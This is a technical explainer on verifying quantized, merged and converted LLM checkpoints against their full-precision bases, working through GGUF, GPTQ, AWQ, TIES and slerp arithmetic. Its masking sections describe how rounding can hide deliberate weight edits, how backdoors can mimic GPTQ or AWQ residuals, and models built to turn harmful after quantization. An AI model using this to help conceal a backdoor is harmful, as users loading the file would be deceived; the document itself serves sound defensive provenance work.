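# Comparing quantized, merged and format-converted checkpoints against full-precision base models

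## What is being compared, and why a checksum does not settle it

A large language model consists of a program that describes a network and a very long list of numbers, called weights, that training sets. Companies such as Alibaba, IBM and Meta publish the weights of some of their models, and anyone may download, run and alter these "open-weight" models. Many people run a smaller or rearranged copy that somebody else made instead of the developer's own files. Comparing that copy with the original is a way to find out whether its maker made only the changes they declared.

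### Weights, tensors and files

A model's weights are stored in tensors, which are rectangular arrays of numbers. Each tensor has a name, a fixed shape and one role in the network. A checkpoint is a file, or a set of files, that holds all of a model's tensors. The published checkpoint of GPT-2, an early language model, has about 137 million weights, and BLOOM's has about 176 billion, according to *Metadata Parsing*, a documentation page from Hugging Face, which runs the main platform for sharing models.

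Full precision means that each weight is a floating-point number of 32 or 16 bits. GPT-2's published weights take 32 bits each and BLOOM's take 16. The term is relative, since converting from 32 bits to 16 already rounds the numbers. Converting between the two common 16-bit formats, F16 and BF16, can also alter some values, because BF16 covers a wider range but keeps fewer digits.

Developers mostly publish checkpoints in the safetensors format. It replaced pickle, an older format that could run hidden code when a user opened the file; a safetensors file holds only numbers and a text header, as PyTorch's *Safetensors* explains. In the layout Hugging Face documents, the first eight bytes give the length of the header, the header lists every tensor, and the raw numbers follow. In GPT-2's file, the entry for the tensor "h.10.ln_1.weight" gives the number type (32-bit), the shape (768 weights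 in a row) and a range of 3,072 bytes, which is four bytes per weight.

GGUF is the file format read by llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on ordinary computers. A single GGUF file contains everything needed to run the model: the tensors, the vocabulary that splits text into pieces, often a template for formatting conversations, and descriptive metadata. Each tensor has its own number type, which may be full precision or one of many low-bit types. Debian's *gguf.md*, a copy of the format's specification, allows the tensor data to differ from the original model "due to quantization or other optimizations for inference". It also provides optional text fields for the name of the parent model and the person who quantized the model, but the format has no way to check what people write in them.

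Converting a model from safetensors to GGUF without quantizing it changes the weight values little or not at all, but it can rename and reorder tensors. The standard converter also reorders the rows of some attention tensors in Llama-family models, as Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) note in *modelDNA*, which describes their tool for inferring a model's parentage from samples of its weights.

### From the developer to the user

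Quantization stores each weight as a low-bit integer code. Each block of neighbouring weights shares a set of scales, and the program that runs the model uses the codes and scales to compute approximations of the original weights, called dequantized weights. A model with seven billion weights takes about 15 GB at 16 bits and roughly 4.4 GB in a common 4-bit GGUF type. GPTQ and AWQ are two other quantization methods, which people use mainly to run models on GPUs.

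Merging combines the weights of several models into one new set without additional training. The models are usually fine-tuned versions of the same base, which means each was trained further on a smaller, more specialised body of data. TIES and DARE, two well-known merging methods, discard some of the weight changes from each fine-tuned model before combining the rest.

Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model, reaches users by the usual route. Alibaba publishes the full-precision checkpoint, and a third-party publisher called bartowski offers a full-precision GGUF version, an importance matrix and quantized files of 23 types. The importance matrix contains statistics from running the model on sample text, which the quantizer uses to identify the weights that matter most. The user picks one of the 23 types, often by size alone. Other models go through more steps, with one person fine-tuning the base,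 another merging two fine-tunes and a third quantizing the merge.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped such family trees for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One version of IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants. Of its eighteen direct children, five were fine-tunes and thirteen were quantized copies. Only two of these children, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their own. Merges were much rarer than other kinds of derivative.

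Download counts give only a rough idea of how many people depend on these intermediaries. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a sample of the most popular models on Hugging Face, quantized models made up 12.2% of downloads in 2025, up from 3.8% the year before. Merged models made up 1.3%. Three groups that mostly repackage other people's models (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. The quantized share is probably higher among language models run on home computers, because the sample also includes small text classifiers and image models, which there is little reason to quantize.

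Derived models are often poorly documented. Hugging Face lets an uploader name the parent model, but the field is optional and no one verifies it. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that fewer than 30% of models name a parent. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's documentation page is on average about twice as long as its child's.

Signatures could fill the gap if the right people made them. A digital signature lets anyone confirm that the holder of a particular key vouched for particular bytes. *Signing ML Artifacts* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2025), guidance from an industry group, recommends listing a hash of every file in the model and signing the list. It also recommends that anyone who alters a model, including by quantizing it, sign the result. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue. Quantized files usually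 have weaker protection. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) describes a chain in which the developer signs the full-precision weights, but a different party publishes the quantized file and implies that it came from those weights, with no signature connecting the two.

### Why the hash of the original is no help

A cryptographic hash, or checksum, is a short string computed from a file. The same bytes always give the same string, and changing a single bit gives an unrelated one. A hash therefore works well for confirming that a download arrived intact, but it cannot measure how much two files differ, because a tiny change and a complete replacement give equally unrelated strings.

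Quantization rewrites almost all of the tensor data, so the hash of a quantized copy never matches the hash of the original. This is true whether or not whoever made it was honest, so a mismatch is not evidence of tampering. Harmless metadata can also change the hash. When llama.cpp's quantizer uses an importance matrix, it writes the matrix's local file path into the output file, so two people can produce identical weights and still get different whole-file hashes. Liu and Tsai avoided this problem by hashing each tensor's data separately.

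A signature on the quantized file would establish who published it, but a dishonest quantizer can validly sign an altered file. The Coalition for Secure AI separates integrity claims ("this model has this hash") from provenance claims ("this model resulted from this process with these inputs"). A signed provenance claim is useful because it commits the signer to something others can test, but it remains an assertion until somebody runs the process again.

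If an examiner repeats the declared conversion and gets a file with the same hash, the published file is what that conversion produces. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because llama.cpp's quantizer can write different bytes on different processors or with different compiler settings even when the conversion is done as declared, and publishers seldom disclose enough to repeat their conversion exactly. The examiner then has to judge the difference between the two files by its size, location and effect.

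### Three explanations for a difference

One explanation is that the publisher did the declared conversion honestly. In that case, every difference from the claimed base (the full-precision model the publisher says the file was made from) comes from rounding, the choice of settings, or the machine that did the conversion.

Another possibility is that no one meant to mislead. The publisher may have started from a lightly fine-tuned version and forgotten to mention it, or from a neighbouring release of the same model. Mistral-7B versions 0.1 and 0.3 are so alike that Bin Adil and Aamir designed their tool to report a tie when a fine-tune matches both equally well. The conversion software may also have been faulty. Liu and Tsai cite a separate study that ran 327 GGUF files and found defective official builds that gave no visible warning.

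The remaining explanation is that someone deliberately altered the weights to change what the model does and did not disclose it. The usual worry is a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave when a certain trigger appears in its input.

Comparing weights can rule out the declared conversion, sometimes decisively, but it cannot by itself show whether a change was malicious. Harmless and malicious fine-tunes apply the same mathematical operation to different training data, and both leave a broad pattern of small changes. Telling them apart takes further evidence, such as which tensors changed and how the model behaves.

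An honest conversion can also produce a harmful file. Researchers have built full-precision models that behave well until someone quantizes them and then turn harmful. The quantizer works correctly in that case, and repeating the conversion reproduces the harmful file exactly. Similarly, if the publisher chose an importance matrix, a repeat run can show that the publisher used it, but not that it was benign. Comparing a copy against its base tests what was done to the base to produce the copy, and assumes the base itself is trustworthy.

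### Masking and mimicking

Legitimate differences introduced by quantization, merging or format conversion can hide an edit, so that the examiner passes an altered file. The examiner can also mistake these differences for an edit and accuse an honest publisher.

Quantization can mask a deliberate edit to a weight. Suppose a weight is 0.131 and the quantized format can hold only 0.12 or 0.14 near that value. Rounding to the nearest value gives 0.14, which is off by 0.009. An editor who wants the weight lower picks 0.12, which is off by 0.011. Compared with the base, the edited weight looks like ordinary rounding, one among billions of similar errors. Published attacks exploit this by reversing the rounding of selected weights during quantization.

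Differences that look like tampering can arise without an attacker. The converter reorders rows in Llama models, which is harmless, but an examiner who compares those tensors row by row without undoing the reordering will find them almost completely different. A faulty build can look even worse. Undisclosed settings have a similar effect, because a publisher may keep some tensors at a higher precision than the file's format name suggests.

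Which error matters more depends on who is using the comparison. Bin Adil and Aamir built their tool for public disputes over who copied whose model. They treat a false accusation as the worst outcome, so the tool is designed to favor giving no verdict when the evidence is mixed. A hospital or bank deciding whether to load a file onto its own machines has little reason to share that preference, because if it rejects a genuine file, it only has to download another.

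### What to compare the file with

The full-precision base is the obvious reference and usually the easiest to obtain. But even a quantized copy with no other changes differs from it at nearly every weight, and this rounding can hide a small edit. Comparison with the base works well for detecting large changes and for checking that the file comes from the right model. The word "base" needs care for a merge, because a merged file should resemble a particular mixture of its declared parents and can differ noticeably from each of them.

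To make a rebuild, the examiner runs the declared conversion on the claimed base. Comparing the published checkpoint with the rebuild removes the effect of rounding, because both have been rounded in the same way. In the example above, the edited weight differs from the rebuild by 0.02, while an unedited weight would match it exactly. The examiner must reproduce the publisher's settings, because any errors in them add differences that don't come from editing.

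Publishers often supply their own full-precision GGUF file, but a rebuild that starts from that file cannot detect edits the publisher made to it before quantizing. Liu and Tsai therefore claim only that their repeat runs certify the last step, from full-precision GGUF to quantized file. For one repository, they also repeated the earlier step, from the developer's checkpoint to the full-precision GGUF, and got the same bytes as the publisher.

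Unrelated models supply a background level, the score two models get when neither descends from the other. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a 4-bit GGUF copy of Mistral-7B with its full-precision parent by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two sets of weights point in the same direction, with 1 meaning identical direction. The copy scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape, a gap that leaves little doubt about its parentage.

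Unrelated models can score much higher on other measures than on cosine similarity. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared how the spread of certain attention weights varies from layer to layer in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and reported a correlation of 0.927. Huawei denied that its model derived from Alibaba's. Unrelated pairs score roughly 0.3 to 0.7 on that measure, so 0.927 is high, but far less striking than a cosine similarity of 0.927 would be, because unrelated pairs can have a cosine similarity close to zero.

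Comparing a checkpoint's similarity score with the scores of unrelated models shows whether it descends from a given base, but very little else. A copy of Mistral-7B with a few thousand altered weights would still score about 0.998 against its parent, because so few weights among seven billion hardly change the average. To find the altered weights, the examiner has to compare individual tensors with those of the base or a rebuild.

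## How GGUF, GPTQ and AWQ change each weight

To compare two checkpoints weight by weight, an examiner needs to know how far quantization alone can move a weight and what pattern the changes form. Both depend on the quantization method. The simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest value that a code can represent. GPTQ, AWQ and most GGUF types start from this rounding but modify it in different ways, which can make an edit harder to detect.

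### Rounding one block by hand

Consider a block of eight weights and 4-bit codes, which are whole numbers from −8 to 7. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, write the rounding as

Q(w) = Δ × Round(w / Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

where N is the number of bits and max|w| is the largest absolute weight in the block. Δ is the block's scale and also its quantization step. The largest absolute weight below is 0.160, so Δ is 0.160 / 8 = 0.02.

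| Weight | Weight ÷ step | Code | Dequantized weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.160 | −8.00 | −8 | −0.16 | 0 |
| 0.131 | 6.55 | 7 | 0.14 | +0.009 |
| 0.047 | 2.35 | 2 | 0.04 | −0.007 |
| −0.012 | −0.60 | −1 | −0.02 | −0.008 |
| 0.006 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.006 |
| −0.073 | −3.65 | −4 | −0.08 | −0.007 |
| 0.098 | 4.90 | 5 | 0.10 | +0.002 |
| −0.035 | −1.75 | −2 | −0.04 | −0.005 |

Each dequantized weight is its code multiplied by the scale.

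Rounding a number to the nearest integer changes it by at most 0.5. Multiplying by the step Δ scales that error, so no weight changes by more than Δ/2, which is 0.01 here.

The typical error is smaller. Lin and colleagues treat the rounding error as roughly uniform, meaning that every value up to half a step is about equally likely, and they put the average absolute error at a quarter of a step. The same assumption gives the root-mean-square error. Averaging e² over the range from −Δ/2 to Δ/2 gives

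(1/Δ) ∫ e² de = Δ²/12

and the square root is Δ/√12, or about 0.29 of a step. For a step of 0.02 that predicts 0.0058, and the eight errors in the table have a root mean square of 0.0062. The assumption is safest when the weights spread over many steps, and weakest for 2-bit types, which have only four codes.

The bound applies to each weight individually, so it can expose even the edit described earlier, which stored 0.131 as 0.12. The error of 0.011 is just over the limit of 0.010, so an examiner who has the base model and reads the scale from the file could flag it.

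Even plain rounding can be off by more than half a step, because the codes stop at 7. A weight of 0.158 in the same block would need code 8, but it gets 7 and comes out as 0.14. The error is 0.018, almost a full step. Any test based on half a step has to allow for weights at the ends of the range.

### The simplest GGUF types

In GGUF type names, the number after the Q is the number of bits in each code. Q8_0 is closest to the example above. *llama.cpp GGML Quantization Type* describes it as round-to-nearest in blocks of 32 weights, where each weight is its code times the block's scale. C-Kernel-Engine, a program for running quantized models, documents the layout as 34 bytes per block, with two for the scale and one for each code. This averages 8.5 bits per weight.

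Q8_0's codes run from −127 to 127, so both ends of the range fit and no weight has the error of almost a full step described above. The error can still slightly exceed half a step, because llama.cpp picks the codes with an exact scale and then saves the scale as a 16-bit number, which can change it by up to 0.05%. At code 127, this can add about 6% of a step to the error. An examiner who sets the limit at exactly half a step would therefore flag some correctly quantized weights.

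Q4_0 uses the same layout with 4-bit codes and averages 4.5 bits per weight. When the weight with the largest magnitude in a block is positive, llama.cpp makes the scale negative so that this weight still gets code −8. Weights of the opposite sign can then be off by up to a full step. Q4_1 also stores a minimum for each block, so the range need not be symmetric around zero.

Storing a minimum helps when a block's weights are spread unevenly around zero. If they run from −0.02 to 0.13, Q4_0 needs a step of 0.13 / 8, or about 0.016. The weight 0.13 gets code −8 and −0.02 gets code 1, so codes 2 to 7 go unused. With a stored minimum of −0.02, the codes cover just the block's own range, and the step falls to 0.15 / 15 = 0.01.

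### K-quants and nested scales

Most popular GGUF files use k-quants, a family of types that groups weights into superblocks of 256. Every superblock contains smaller blocks with their own scales, and the scales are themselves low-bit codes. In Q4_K, a dequantized weight is

w = (D × s) × q − (M × m)

where q is the weight's code, from 0 to 15. The integers s and m, from 0 to 63, set the scale and minimum of a block of 32 weights. D and M are 16-bit numbers that all 256 weights share. The step is therefore D × s.

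The layouts below come from the definitions in llama.cpp.

| Type | Blocks in a superblock | Possible codes | Stored for each block | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2_K | 16 of 16 weights | 4 | 4-bit scale and minimum | 2.625 |
| Q3_K | 16 of 16 weights | 8 | 6-bit scale | 3.4375 |
| Q4_K | 8 of 32 weights | 16 | 6-bit scale and minimum | 4.5 |
| Q5_K | 8 of 32 weights | 32 | 6-bit scale and minimum | 5.5 |
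| Q6_K | 16 of 16 weights | 64 | 8-bit scale | 6.5625 |

Two comments in that source file are misleading for anyone writing a decoder. One lists sixteen blocks of 32 weights per super-block for Q4_K and Q5_K, which would total 512 weights. *Explanation of the new k-quant methods* correctly gives eight blocks, or 256 weights. The other comment lists Q2_K at 2.5625 bits per weight, but the fields in a Q2_K super-block add up to 84 bytes, or 2.625 bits per weight.

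Nesting the scales means rounding the scales as well as the weights. In Q4_K, llama.cpp gives the largest scale in a superblock the value 63 and expresses the others as whole numbers relative to it. A block whose scale is a tenth of the largest should get 6.3 but is rounded to 6, so its step shrinks by about 5%, which slightly changes the set of values available to every weight in that block.

### The scale search and the importance matrix

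Dividing the largest weight by 8 is a quick way to set a scale, but usually not the most accurate. K-quants search for a better one. If the codes q stay the same, the scale that minimises the squared error is

s = Σ(h × w × q) / Σ(h × q²)

where h says how much each weight's error counts. With equal importance, the eight weights worked by hand give 3.155 / 163 = 0.0194 instead of 0.02. The root-mean-square error falls from 0.0062 to 0.0055, and seven of the eight dequantized weights change slightly. The weight −0.160 now lies beyond the end of the range, because the lowest code stands for −0.155.

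Changing the scale can change which code is nearest to a weight, so the quantizer repeats the calculation from several starting scales and keeps the best result. Q4_K and Q5_K search for the scale and the minimum together. Because the search uses floating-point arithmetic, the same block can get different scales on different processors or with different compilers.

An importance matrix changes h. Kawrakow's *Add ability to use importance matrix for all k-quants* extended the weighted search to Q3_K, Q4_K, Q5_K and Q6_K. The matrix has one value for each tensor column, based on how large the inputs to that column were on the sample text. For Q4_K and Q5_K, the code multiplies this value by √(σ² + w²), where σ² is the mean squared weight in the superblock, so larger weights count for more. For Q6_K, the code uses the matrix value alone.

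If the importance matrix makes the weight 0.131 ten times as important as each of the other seven, the best scale becomes 0.0189. The error on that weight falls from 0.0045 to 0.0012, while the error on −0.160 rises from 0.0052 to 0.0089. The dequantized weights change even though the codes do not. An examiner who repeats the conversion with a different matrix gets many small differences like these, and some different codes. Without a matrix, llama.cpp uses a separate routine with its own search, so a rebuild that omits it is a poor substitute for one that uses the original matrix.

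For k-quants, Kawrakow's code rounds the scales and minimums first, then picks each code again as the nearest one to the original weight. Any quantized weight whose code is between the lowest and highest must therefore lie within half a step of the base weight. Weights at the lowest or highest code can miss by more, because the search or the rounding of the scale can leave the original weight outside the range. If a weight with a code between those two differs from the base by more than half a step, this routine did not produce its code from the claimed base.

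The rule cannot show whether the scale itself has been altered. In a Q4_K block, lowering a scale of 63 by one unit shortens the step by 1.6%, which moves a weight with code 15 by about a quarter of a step and a weight with code 1 by almost nothing. If someone made this change and then chose the nearest codes again, the block would still satisfy the rule.

### What a GGUF type name leaves open

A single step size poorly describes GGUF's i-quants, the types whose names begin with IQ. Kawrakow, posting as ikawrakow, describes IQ4_XS and IQ4_NL as non-linear, meaning that the gaps between neighbouring values are uneven. The bound on rounding error is therefore half the local gap instead of half a step. Some smaller i-quants represent groups of weights with patterns from a fixed table, which has 256 patterns in IQ2_XXS. The best pattern for a group can fit one of its weights poorly, so the half-step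 bound does not apply to individual weights.

*Add missing GGUF quantization types (TQ1_0, TQ2_0, MXFP4)*, a change to Hugging Face's documentation, lists two ternary types and a 4-bit floating-point type. The ternary types allow only three values per weight before scaling. The list also classes Q8_0 and Q4_0 as legacy types.

A file's name usually describes only the bulk of its tensors. llama.cpp's *ggml : add SOTA 2,3,4,5,6 bit k-quantizations* introduced the K-quant family, whose files have mixed several types from the start. It originally stored the output tensor of every such file as Q5_K. *quantize*, the manual for llama.cpp's quantization tool, reports an average of 4.89 bits per weight for a Q4_K_M copy of Llama-3.1-8B, whereas pure Q4_K would average 4.5. If the other tensors are all Q6_K, they contain about a fifth of the weights.

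Options in the same tool let a publisher choose a type for any tensor, leave the output tensor unquantized or remove whole layers. Another option quantizes an already quantized file, which rounds the weights twice, and the errors can add up to more than half a step of the final type. Norm weights, the short lists of numbers that rescale a layer's inputs, normally stay at full precision in files that llama.cpp makes, so a change to them is hard to attribute to rounding.

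A tensor's type also doesn't show which algorithm chose its codes. GGUF is a container, and the codes in a Q4_0 tensor need not be the nearest ones. *GGUF Export* documents how Brevitas, a quantization library from the chipmaker Xilinx, can run GPTQ, AWQ or several other algorithms and save the result as Q4_0 or Q4_1. Any program that reads GGUF can run the file, but a half-step test would reject it even though the publisher has done nothing wrong.

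### GPTQ moves an error into later weights

Plain rounding and k-quants try to keep the weights themselves accurate. GPTQ tries to keep the layer's output accurate, and accepts larger errors in the weights to do so. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, set the goal as minimising

‖WX − ŴX‖²

where W is the layer's original weight matrix, Ŵ is the quantized one, and X contains the inputs that reach the layer when the model runs on sample text. Each column of W multiplies one input, and each row produces one output. The algorithm works through one layer at a time:

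1. Run the sample text and record the inputs X.
2. Compute H = 2XXᵀ, which captures how strong each input is and how the inputs rise and fall together. Add a small constant to its diagonal to keep the arithmetic stable, then invert it.
3. Round the first column of W to the nearest values on a grid fixed in advance.
4. In every row, adjust the weights that are still unrounded so that they offset the error just made.
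5. Round the next column, starting from its adjusted values, and continue to the last.

For a weight w_q, the adjustment to the remaining weights is

δ = −(w_q − quant(w_q)) / [H⁻¹]_qq × (H⁻¹)_:,q

where quant(w_q) is the rounded value. The fraction is the rounding error, scaled by how hard it is to compensate for, and the last term spreads it over the other columns according to how closely their inputs are related.

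For example, suppose a row has the weights 0.131 and 0.052, a step of 0.02, and two equally strong inputs with a correlation of 0.8. The first weight rounds to 0.14, which is 0.009 too high. For these inputs, GPTQ lowers the second weight by 0.8 times that error, or 0.0072, to 0.0448, which then rounds to 0.04. Plain rounding would have taken 0.052 to 0.06.

The second weight has now moved by 0.012, which is more than half a step, but the output is closer to the original than with plain rounding. When both inputs equal 1, the original weights give 0.183, plain rounding gives 0.20, and GPTQ gives 0.18.

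In GPTQ, the half-step bound still applies to the last rounding of each weight, measured from its adjusted value, but the published file doesn't contain that value. The distance from the base weight also includes all the earlier adjustments, so it has no fixed limit. The first column gets plain rounding, and every later column can carry corrections from the ones before it. Errors within a row are also related, since one partly cancels another. Plain rounding on the same grid gives the smallest possible error for each weight, so GPTQ's total weight error is at least as large.

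Frantar and colleagues use the same column order for every row because the layer inputs, and therefore H, are the same for every row. An earlier method, Optimal Brain Quantization, chose the next weight separately in each row, which was too slow for large models. To save time, GPTQ also applies its corrections in batches of 128 columns. Batching delays some corrections but changes them only by small arithmetic differences, so it should not leave a visible break at every 128th column. Lin and colleagues note that GPTQ needs to reorder columns for some models, including LLaMA-7B. In a reordered file, the corrections build up in the new order rather than from left to right.

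Accumulated arithmetic errors can change weights much more. Frantar and colleagues found that these errors could push the weights not yet quantized in the wrong direction and ruin a layer. In models with more than a few billion weights, this almost certainly happened in at least a few layers until they reformulated the calculation. A badly distorted layer in a GPTQ file may therefore come from poor software.

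GPTQ's residual is difficult to tell from a careful edit because both can leave the model's output on ordinary text nearly unchanged. GPTQ places its errors where they have little effect on the sample text, and someone who inserts a backdoor needs the model to behave normally until the trigger appears.

### AWQ rescales whole channels

AWQ is based on the observation that the weights that matter most are those that multiply the largest inputs. Lin and colleagues quantized OPT-6.7B, a language model from Meta, to 3 bits and measured its perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity was 10.86 at full precision and 23.54 after plain rounding. They then tried keeping 1% of the channels at 16 bits, where a channel is one input to the layer together with the column of weights that multiplies it. Perplexity fell to 11.39 when they chose the channels with the largest inputs,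 but only to 22.37 when they chose those with the largest weights.

Storing a few channels at 16 bits is awkward for hardware, so AWQ protects them by scaling. It multiplies an important column by a factor s before rounding and divides the matching input by s, which leaves the layer's output unchanged apart from rounding:

Q(w × s) × (x / s)

The rounding error in the scaled weight is still at most half a step, and dividing by s makes it smaller. This works as long as the scaled weight does not become the largest in its group and widen the step for all the others. With s = 2 on the most important 1% of channels, the step changed in 8.2% of groups, the average error in the protected channels fell to about 52% of its previous level, and perplexity fell to 11.92. With s = 4, the step changed in 21.2% of groups and perplexity rose to 12.36, because the wider steps increased the error in the unprotected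 weights.

The full method gives every channel its own scaling factor. This factor is the average size of the channel's inputs on sample text, raised to a power α between 0 and 1, where α = 0 means no scaling. AWQ tries a range of values for α and keeps the one that changes the layer's output least. It then clips some of the largest weights to reduce the overall error, so those weights can differ from their original values by more than half a step.

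*On-Device Qwen2.5* (2025), which describes running an AWQ model on a small hardware board, says that such a model stores the codes, along with scaling factors and zero values that are shared by groups of 128 weights by default. A group's scaling factor sets its step, and its zero value does much the same job as a GGUF minimum. The channel factors s are not stored separately, because AWQ folds the division by s into the preceding operation. That operation is often a norm, whose weights AWQ divides by s, but it can also be another weight matrix.

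In a channel with scale s = 2 and a quantization step of 0.02, AWQ doubles a weight of 0.047 to 0.094 and rounds it to 0.10. It also halves the channel's norm weight, from 0.8 to 0.4 in this example. The layer then behaves as if the weight were 0.05, only 0.003 from the base. But in a direct comparison with the base file, the stored weight is 0.10 instead of 0.047, a difference of more than two and a half steps, and the norm weight is half its original value.

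AWQ multiplies every weight in a column by the same factor s, so the residual is approximately (s − 1) times the original column. It divides the corresponding norm weight by s to compensate. An examiner expecting noise will instead find whole columns scaled by a constant and some norm weights far from the base. One norm usually feeds the query, key and value matrices of an attention layer, in which case all three must carry the same factors. The examiner has to undo this scaling before comparing anything else.

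Someone who wanted to amplify a channel could make only one of these changes. The factors would then no longer cancel, and the layer's output would change.

### How large one step is in practice

A step of 0.02 is large in a tensor whose weights are mostly below 0.05 but small in one whose weights reach 2. So to compare formats, Liu and Tsai divided the change from a one-step edit by the standard deviation of the tensor's dequantized weights. They made the edits at random positions in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The root-mean-square errors in the table are the median step divided by √12.

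| Type | Median step, in standard deviations | Approximate root-mean-square rounding error |
|---|---|---|
| Q4_K | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Q5_K | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Q6_K | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Each extra bit doubles the number of codes and roughly halves the step. A direct check on 2,000 weights of the smaller 0.5B model gave a step of 0.277 standard deviations for Q4_K, so the result does not seem specific to one model size, though both models come from the same family. These figures are medians, and the step varies between blocks. For 0.43% of the Q4_K weights, the step was less than 0.1 standard deviations.

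The figures are also consistent with a measurement on another model. If rounding errors are unrelated to the weights, an error of 0.08 standard deviations should give a cosine similarity of about 0.997 between a Q4_K copy and its base. Bin Adil and Aamir measured 0.998 for their 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B.

Liu and Tsai did not give step sizes for Q8_0 or Q4_0, but a rough estimate is possible. In a block of 32 normally distributed weights, the largest is typically about 2.3 standard deviations from zero. Dividing that by 127 gives a Q8_0 step of about 0.02 standard deviations, and dividing it by 8 gives a Q4_0 step of about 0.29. A one-step edit and the rounding error are therefore both about sixteen times as large in a Q4_0 file as in a Q8_0 file.

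The final table assumes that the publisher used the declared method correctly and that the examiner compares the dequantized weights directly with the base.

| Method | Limit on how far a weight can move | What the residual looks like | Edit that looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | Slightly over half a step | Fine noise without a pattern | A very light fine-tune |
| Q4_0 without an imatrix | Half a step, or up to a full step at one end of the range | Coarse noise, with larger errors on a few extreme weights | Rounding a few large weights the wrong way |
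| K-quants | Half a step inside the range, with no fixed limit at its ends | Noise whose size varies from block to block | Small changes to block scales |
| K-quants with an imatrix | The same as other k-quants | Less noise in columns with large inputs, and more in others | An edit aimed at selected columns |
| GPTQ | Half a step from the adjusted weight, with no fixed limit from the base | Errors that partly cancel within a row and have little effect on ordinary text | A backdoor tuned to preserve normal behaviour |
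| AWQ | No useful limit until the examiner undoes the scaling; then half a step divided by s, except for clipped weights | Whole columns multiplied by a constant, with matching changes in the preceding operation | Amplifying chosen channels, or editing norm weights |

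## How TIES, DARE and other merges change each weight

Quantization usually keeps a weight within about one quantization step of its original value. Merging has no such limit, because the distance a weight moves depends on the parent models' training. An examiner needs the parents and the merge settings, as well as the base, to judge a merged checkpoint.

*Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) describes mergekit, an open-source tool from the company Arcee that people have used to make thousands of merges. Its main methods require parent models with the same architecture and starting weights, which in practice means fine-tunes of one base model.

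### Task vectors and weighted averages

A task vector is the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights of its base:

τ = θ_ft − θ_base

Here θ stands for all of a model's weights. If fine-tuning moved one weight from 0.131 to 0.133, the task vector's entry for it is +0.002.

Linear averaging, the simplest merge, multiplies each parent by a mixing proportion p and adds the results:

θ_merged = p₁θ₁ + p₂θ₂ + … + pₙθₙ

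If the proportions sum to 1, subtracting the base from the merge leaves a residual of p₁τ₁ + … + pₙτₙ, which mixes the parents' task vectors in the same proportions. If they sum to 0.9, the merge also shrinks the base's contribution by a tenth, and nearly every weight is too small.

Task arithmetic avoids that problem by adding scaled task vectors to an intact base:

θ_merged = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + … + λₙτₙ

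The scaling factors λ can be negative and can sum to any value. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Adding a random vector of the same size changed neither figure, so the size of a residual is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour.

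Ilharco and colleagues also found that task vectors for different image-recognition tasks were close to orthogonal (their cosine similarity was near zero), except when the tasks were similar, such as two that both involved reading digits. The average of two orthogonal task vectors of equal length is only 1/√2, or about 0.71, times as long as either. An evenly averaged merge can therefore be closer to the base than either parent is.

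### Spherical interpolation

Spherical interpolation, or slerp, combines two models by moving along an arc between them instead of a straight line. If Ω is the angle between the parents' weights and t runs from 0 (all first model) to 1 (all second model), then

θ_merged = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] θ₁ + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] θ₂

For small angles, sin x is almost equal to x, so the two fractions become 1 − t and t, which is linear averaging. Bin Adil and Aamir put the cosine similarity between fine-tunes of a shared base at 0.99 or higher. At 0.99, the angle is 0.14 radians. Halfway between the parents, each fraction is 0.5013 instead of 0.5, so slerp makes the weights 0.25% larger than averaging would. This correction is small even compared with the difference between the parents, which is about 14% of their length. When the two sets of weights point in almost the same direction, mergekit skips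 the formula and averages them.

The proportions can vary within one merge. Hugging Face's tutorial *Merge Large Language Models with mergekit* gives a slerp configuration for two fine-tunes of Mistral-7B in which t for the attention tensors goes from 0 in the first layer to 1 in the last, through 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7. For the feed-forward tensors, which make up most of the rest of each layer, t is 1 minus the attention value. In the first layer, the attention tensors therefore come entirely from one parent and the feed-forward tensors entirely from the other. Bin Adil and Aamir recovered both curves from samples of the merged weights. An examiner who expects one fixed mixture would see abrupt differences between neighbouring tensors and might suspect that someone had replaced some of them.

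### TIES

Averaging weakens a change that only one parent made, and opposite changes cancel out. TIES, which Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, introduced, tries to reduce both effects in three steps:

1. Trim. In each task vector, keep the largest changes by absolute size and set the rest to zero. The share kept is the density.
2. Elect a sign. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the sum.
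3. Average the agreeing values. Take the mean of the remaining changes that have the elected sign, and ignore zeros and changes with the opposite sign.

The method then multiplies the result by a scaling factor λ and adds it to the base. The examples below use λ = 1 and changes much larger than real ones to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Plain average | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
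| First weight | +0.04 | −0.01 (trimmed) | +0.02 | +0.017 | +0.03 |
| Second weight | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.01 | −0.003 | −0.05 |

For the first weight, trimming removes model B's change, leaving +0.04 and +0.02, which average +0.03. For the second weight, no change is small enough to trim. The three changes sum to −0.01, so the elected sign is negative. Only model B's change is negative, so the merge applies that change in full, which is fifteen times the plain average of all three.

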